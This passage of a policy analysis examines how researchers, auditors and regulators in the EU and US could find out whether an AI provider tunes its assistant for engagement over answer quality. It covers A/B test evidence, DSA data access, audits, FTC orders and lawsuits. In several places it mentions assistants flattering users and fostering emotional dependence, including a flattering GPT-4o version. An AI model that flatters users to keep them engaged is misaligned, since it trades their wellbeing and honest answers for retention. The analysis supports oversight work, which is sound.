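The informative cases are those in which the more engaging version gives worse answers. Suppose that OpenAI chose between two versions 40 times, and that in 28 of those choices the more engaging version also gave better answers. An outsider could learn little about OpenAI's motives from those 28 choices. If it picked the more engaging version in 10 of the other 12, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A company that was indifferent between engagement and quality would pick the more engaging version at least that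 often only about 2% of the time, and one that put quality first would do so even less often.

Even with more data, this analysis couldn't fully separate a preference for engagement from a preference for quality, because no test captures everything that makes an answer good, and return visits may reflect some of what the tests miss. A company could therefore have a positive $\beta_E$ because it sensibly trusted return visits over its tests as a measure of quality. The launch criteria and records of exceptions would help, since they might show what staff thought a rise in retention meant.

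Provider data would also solve the problem of sample size. If OpenAI gave a new version to 1% of its 159.1 million EU search users, and 2% of those people were susceptible, about 32,000 susceptible people would receive it. By comparing them with an equally large group of susceptible people on the old version, researchers could detect a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. With the random panel of 3,140 people, they could detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. They would still have to find a way to identify susceptible people in the provider's data.

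### What a provider could hold back

OpenAI would probably find the A/B results hardest to refuse, because the recitals name them. Access to documents is less certain. The Act never defines "data", as Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier*, and platforms tend to interpret it as ready-made sets of aggregated numbers. Van de Kerkhof also doubts whether Article 40(4) covers internal policy documents.

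Researchers may be able to get some documents by another route, because the provider has to supply documentation with the data. If OpenAI supplies a table of A/B tests with a column marked "passed", researchers could ask for the launch criteria, since they need to know what a version had to do to pass. A request for the composition of the reward signals is harder to justify in this way. If the coordinator refused it, researchers could publish what they found in the A/B results and urge the Commission to ask about the rewards under its own, wider powers.

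The exact weights of reward signals are plausible trade secrets, since a rival could copy them. But under the recitals, commercial interests shouldn't lead automatically to refusal and should instead affect how the provider gives access. OpenAI might let researchers see the weights only on a secure system, or supply rounded figures. To detect tuning toward engagement, researchers would usually need to know only whether a signal for continued conversation exists and whether it is weighted more heavily than correctness.

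Secrecy creates a problem later, because vetted researchers have promised to publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi worry that other scientists won't be able to check results based on data they can't see. The team should settle in advance what it can publish. It might agree to keep individual tests confidential but publish its estimate of $\beta_E$, along with the number of conflicts and how OpenAI resolved them.

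Privacy is easier to protect in this request than in most studies of assistants, because researchers wouldn't need to read anyone's conversations for any of the five items. Totals for groups of at least 1,000 people would be enough. Goanta and Iamnitchi's request failed partly over data security and how they would publish without exposing personal data, so asking for less may improve the chances of approval. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EU's joint board of data protection authorities, add that a provider which identifies systemic risks will probably have to assess the effects on data protection too. It might be worth researchers requesting that assessment as well.

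Relying on totals means trusting the provider's labels. If OpenAI's software labels 0.5% of users as showing signs of emotional dependence, outsiders can't check the figure without reading conversations. A compromise would be to ask OpenAI to run the same software on conversations that users have donated to researchers, who could then compare its labels with their own.

The provider also decides what data to collect and keep, which limits what researchers can request. If OpenAI never measured regret, it could truthfully answer that it has no such data. A company that expected requests might stop running wellbeing studies, delete test results after a few months, or make its launch decisions in unrecorded meetings. These practices may be innocent, since companies routinely delete old data, but researchers still couldn't get the information.

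Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for raw records as well as finished measures. With logs of when people used ChatGPT, they could calculate retention themselves and look for signs of compulsive use, such as repeated sessions between two and five in the morning. They couldn't tell from the logs how people felt, but the Act requires providers to assess risks to mental wellbeing and to keep the supporting documents for at least three years. A provider with millions of retention figures and no measure of wellbeing would have to explain how it assessed those risks.

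### Risk assessments and audits

Each designated service must assess its systemic risks every year, and also before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must also pay for an independent audit each year. Auditors can see internal data and question staff, so in principle they could examine launch decisions without waiting for a researcher to apply for data access.

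Auditors sometimes contradict the company that pays them. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting, Pornhub's auditor, rejected the site's reasons for refusing site-wide age verification and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. But they note that the audit reports measure companies against the risks named in the Act and don't establish whether users are safe. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI has a procedure for assessing emotional dependence without asking whether OpenAI chooses which model to release based on user retention.

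ChatGPT's reports would become public around April 2028 if they follow the timing of the first designated services, which published theirs about fifteen months after their duties began. Providers can remove confidential passages before publication. The Commission refused a request for a large social media company's 2023 risk assessment, and the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) records a finding of maladministration.

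Regulators can act on a company's weak risk assessment even if they can't prove what the company intended. On 6 November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objected to the way TikTok's feed shows people more and more of whatever they interact with, including videos about sadness and isolation. The Wall Street Journal had demonstrated something similar with bots five years earlier. The Commission's preliminary findings concern how TikTok assessed and reduced the risk, so it doesn't have to show that TikTok wanted to keep sad people watching these videos.

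The same approach would work for an assistant. OpenAI would have to assess and reduce the risk from flattery, whether the flattery came from engagement tuning or unintended drift. This makes enforcement easier, but it also means a successful case might never establish intent.

The European Commission can consider several years of a company's risk assessments together. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) criticised Meta for leaving the risk of scam ads largely unchanged across its first four annual assessments. A company that reported emotional dependence as a risk every year but never changed its launch criteria could face similar criticism. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $2.1 billion for OpenAI based on its projected 2026 revenue.

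### Compelled disclosure in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of Article 40, but American regulators and courts can reach companies that the EU hasn't designated.

| Route | Who sees the records first | What it can reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | A/B results and patterns of use | Covers only designated services, and is slow |
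| EU regulators' demands | The Commission and coordinators | Internal documents and explanations of algorithms | Serves enforcement, and much stays confidential |
| Audits under the Act | Auditors the provider pays | Whether procedures exist and work | May never examine launch decisions |
| FTC orders | FTC staff | How companies profit from and monitor engagement | The FTC decides what to publish |
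| Court discovery | The parties to a lawsuit | Messages, memos and testimony about decisions | Depends on the claims, and may end in a settlement |
| State chatbot laws | State agencies | Safety procedures and crisis referrals | Require little data on engagement |

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to report on chatbots that act as companions. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI. The FTC asked how they make money from user engagement and how they test for harm before and after release, with a focus on children and teenagers. It can issue such orders without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

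Those questions are close to what an outsider would want to ask, and Character.AI has to answer them even though Article 40 doesn't cover it. But researchers can't choose the questions, and they can't analyse the answers until the FTC publishes something. The FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and took almost four years to publish a report.

Discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, reveals the most about how people made decisions. Lawyers can demand emails and question staff under oath. They might find the launch memo for HH, the flattering GPT-4o version, or learn what the product team meant when it counted users' daily returns to the assistant in a version's favour. An Article 40 request is unlikely to produce that kind of evidence.

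Courts can also order providers to hand over conversations in discovery. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a US court ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The publishers wanted to see whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and they can't simply pass the records to researchers who want to count engagement hooks. But the order shows that a judge may consider privacy and still require large-scale disclosure.

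Lawsuits against social media companies have already made internal wellbeing research public. According to a court filing by US school districts that became public in November 2025, a Meta study found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and Meta then ended the project. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. The filing is one side's selection of the evidence, so it can't settle that dispute, but researchers can now request the study by name.

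Many cases never get that far. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several lawsuits from families, and a settlement usually leaves the evidence under seal. Plaintiffs also need a serious injury and a claim that the law recognises. Someone who spends twenty minutes more a day with an assistant than they would like has little reason to sue, although such overuse may be the most common effect of engagement tuning.

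State laws on chatbots have so far focused on the most acute dangers. New York requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, has similar rules and also requires companies to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often their chatbots referred users to crisis services. An earlier draft of the California law would have required companies to act against unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but legislators removed that requirement.

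The number of crisis referrals is poor evidence of engagement tuning, since it could rise because more people are in distress or because the software has become better at detecting distress. But California's law also lets people sue if a violation injures them, and those lawsuits could give their lawyers access to records that the annual reports leave out.
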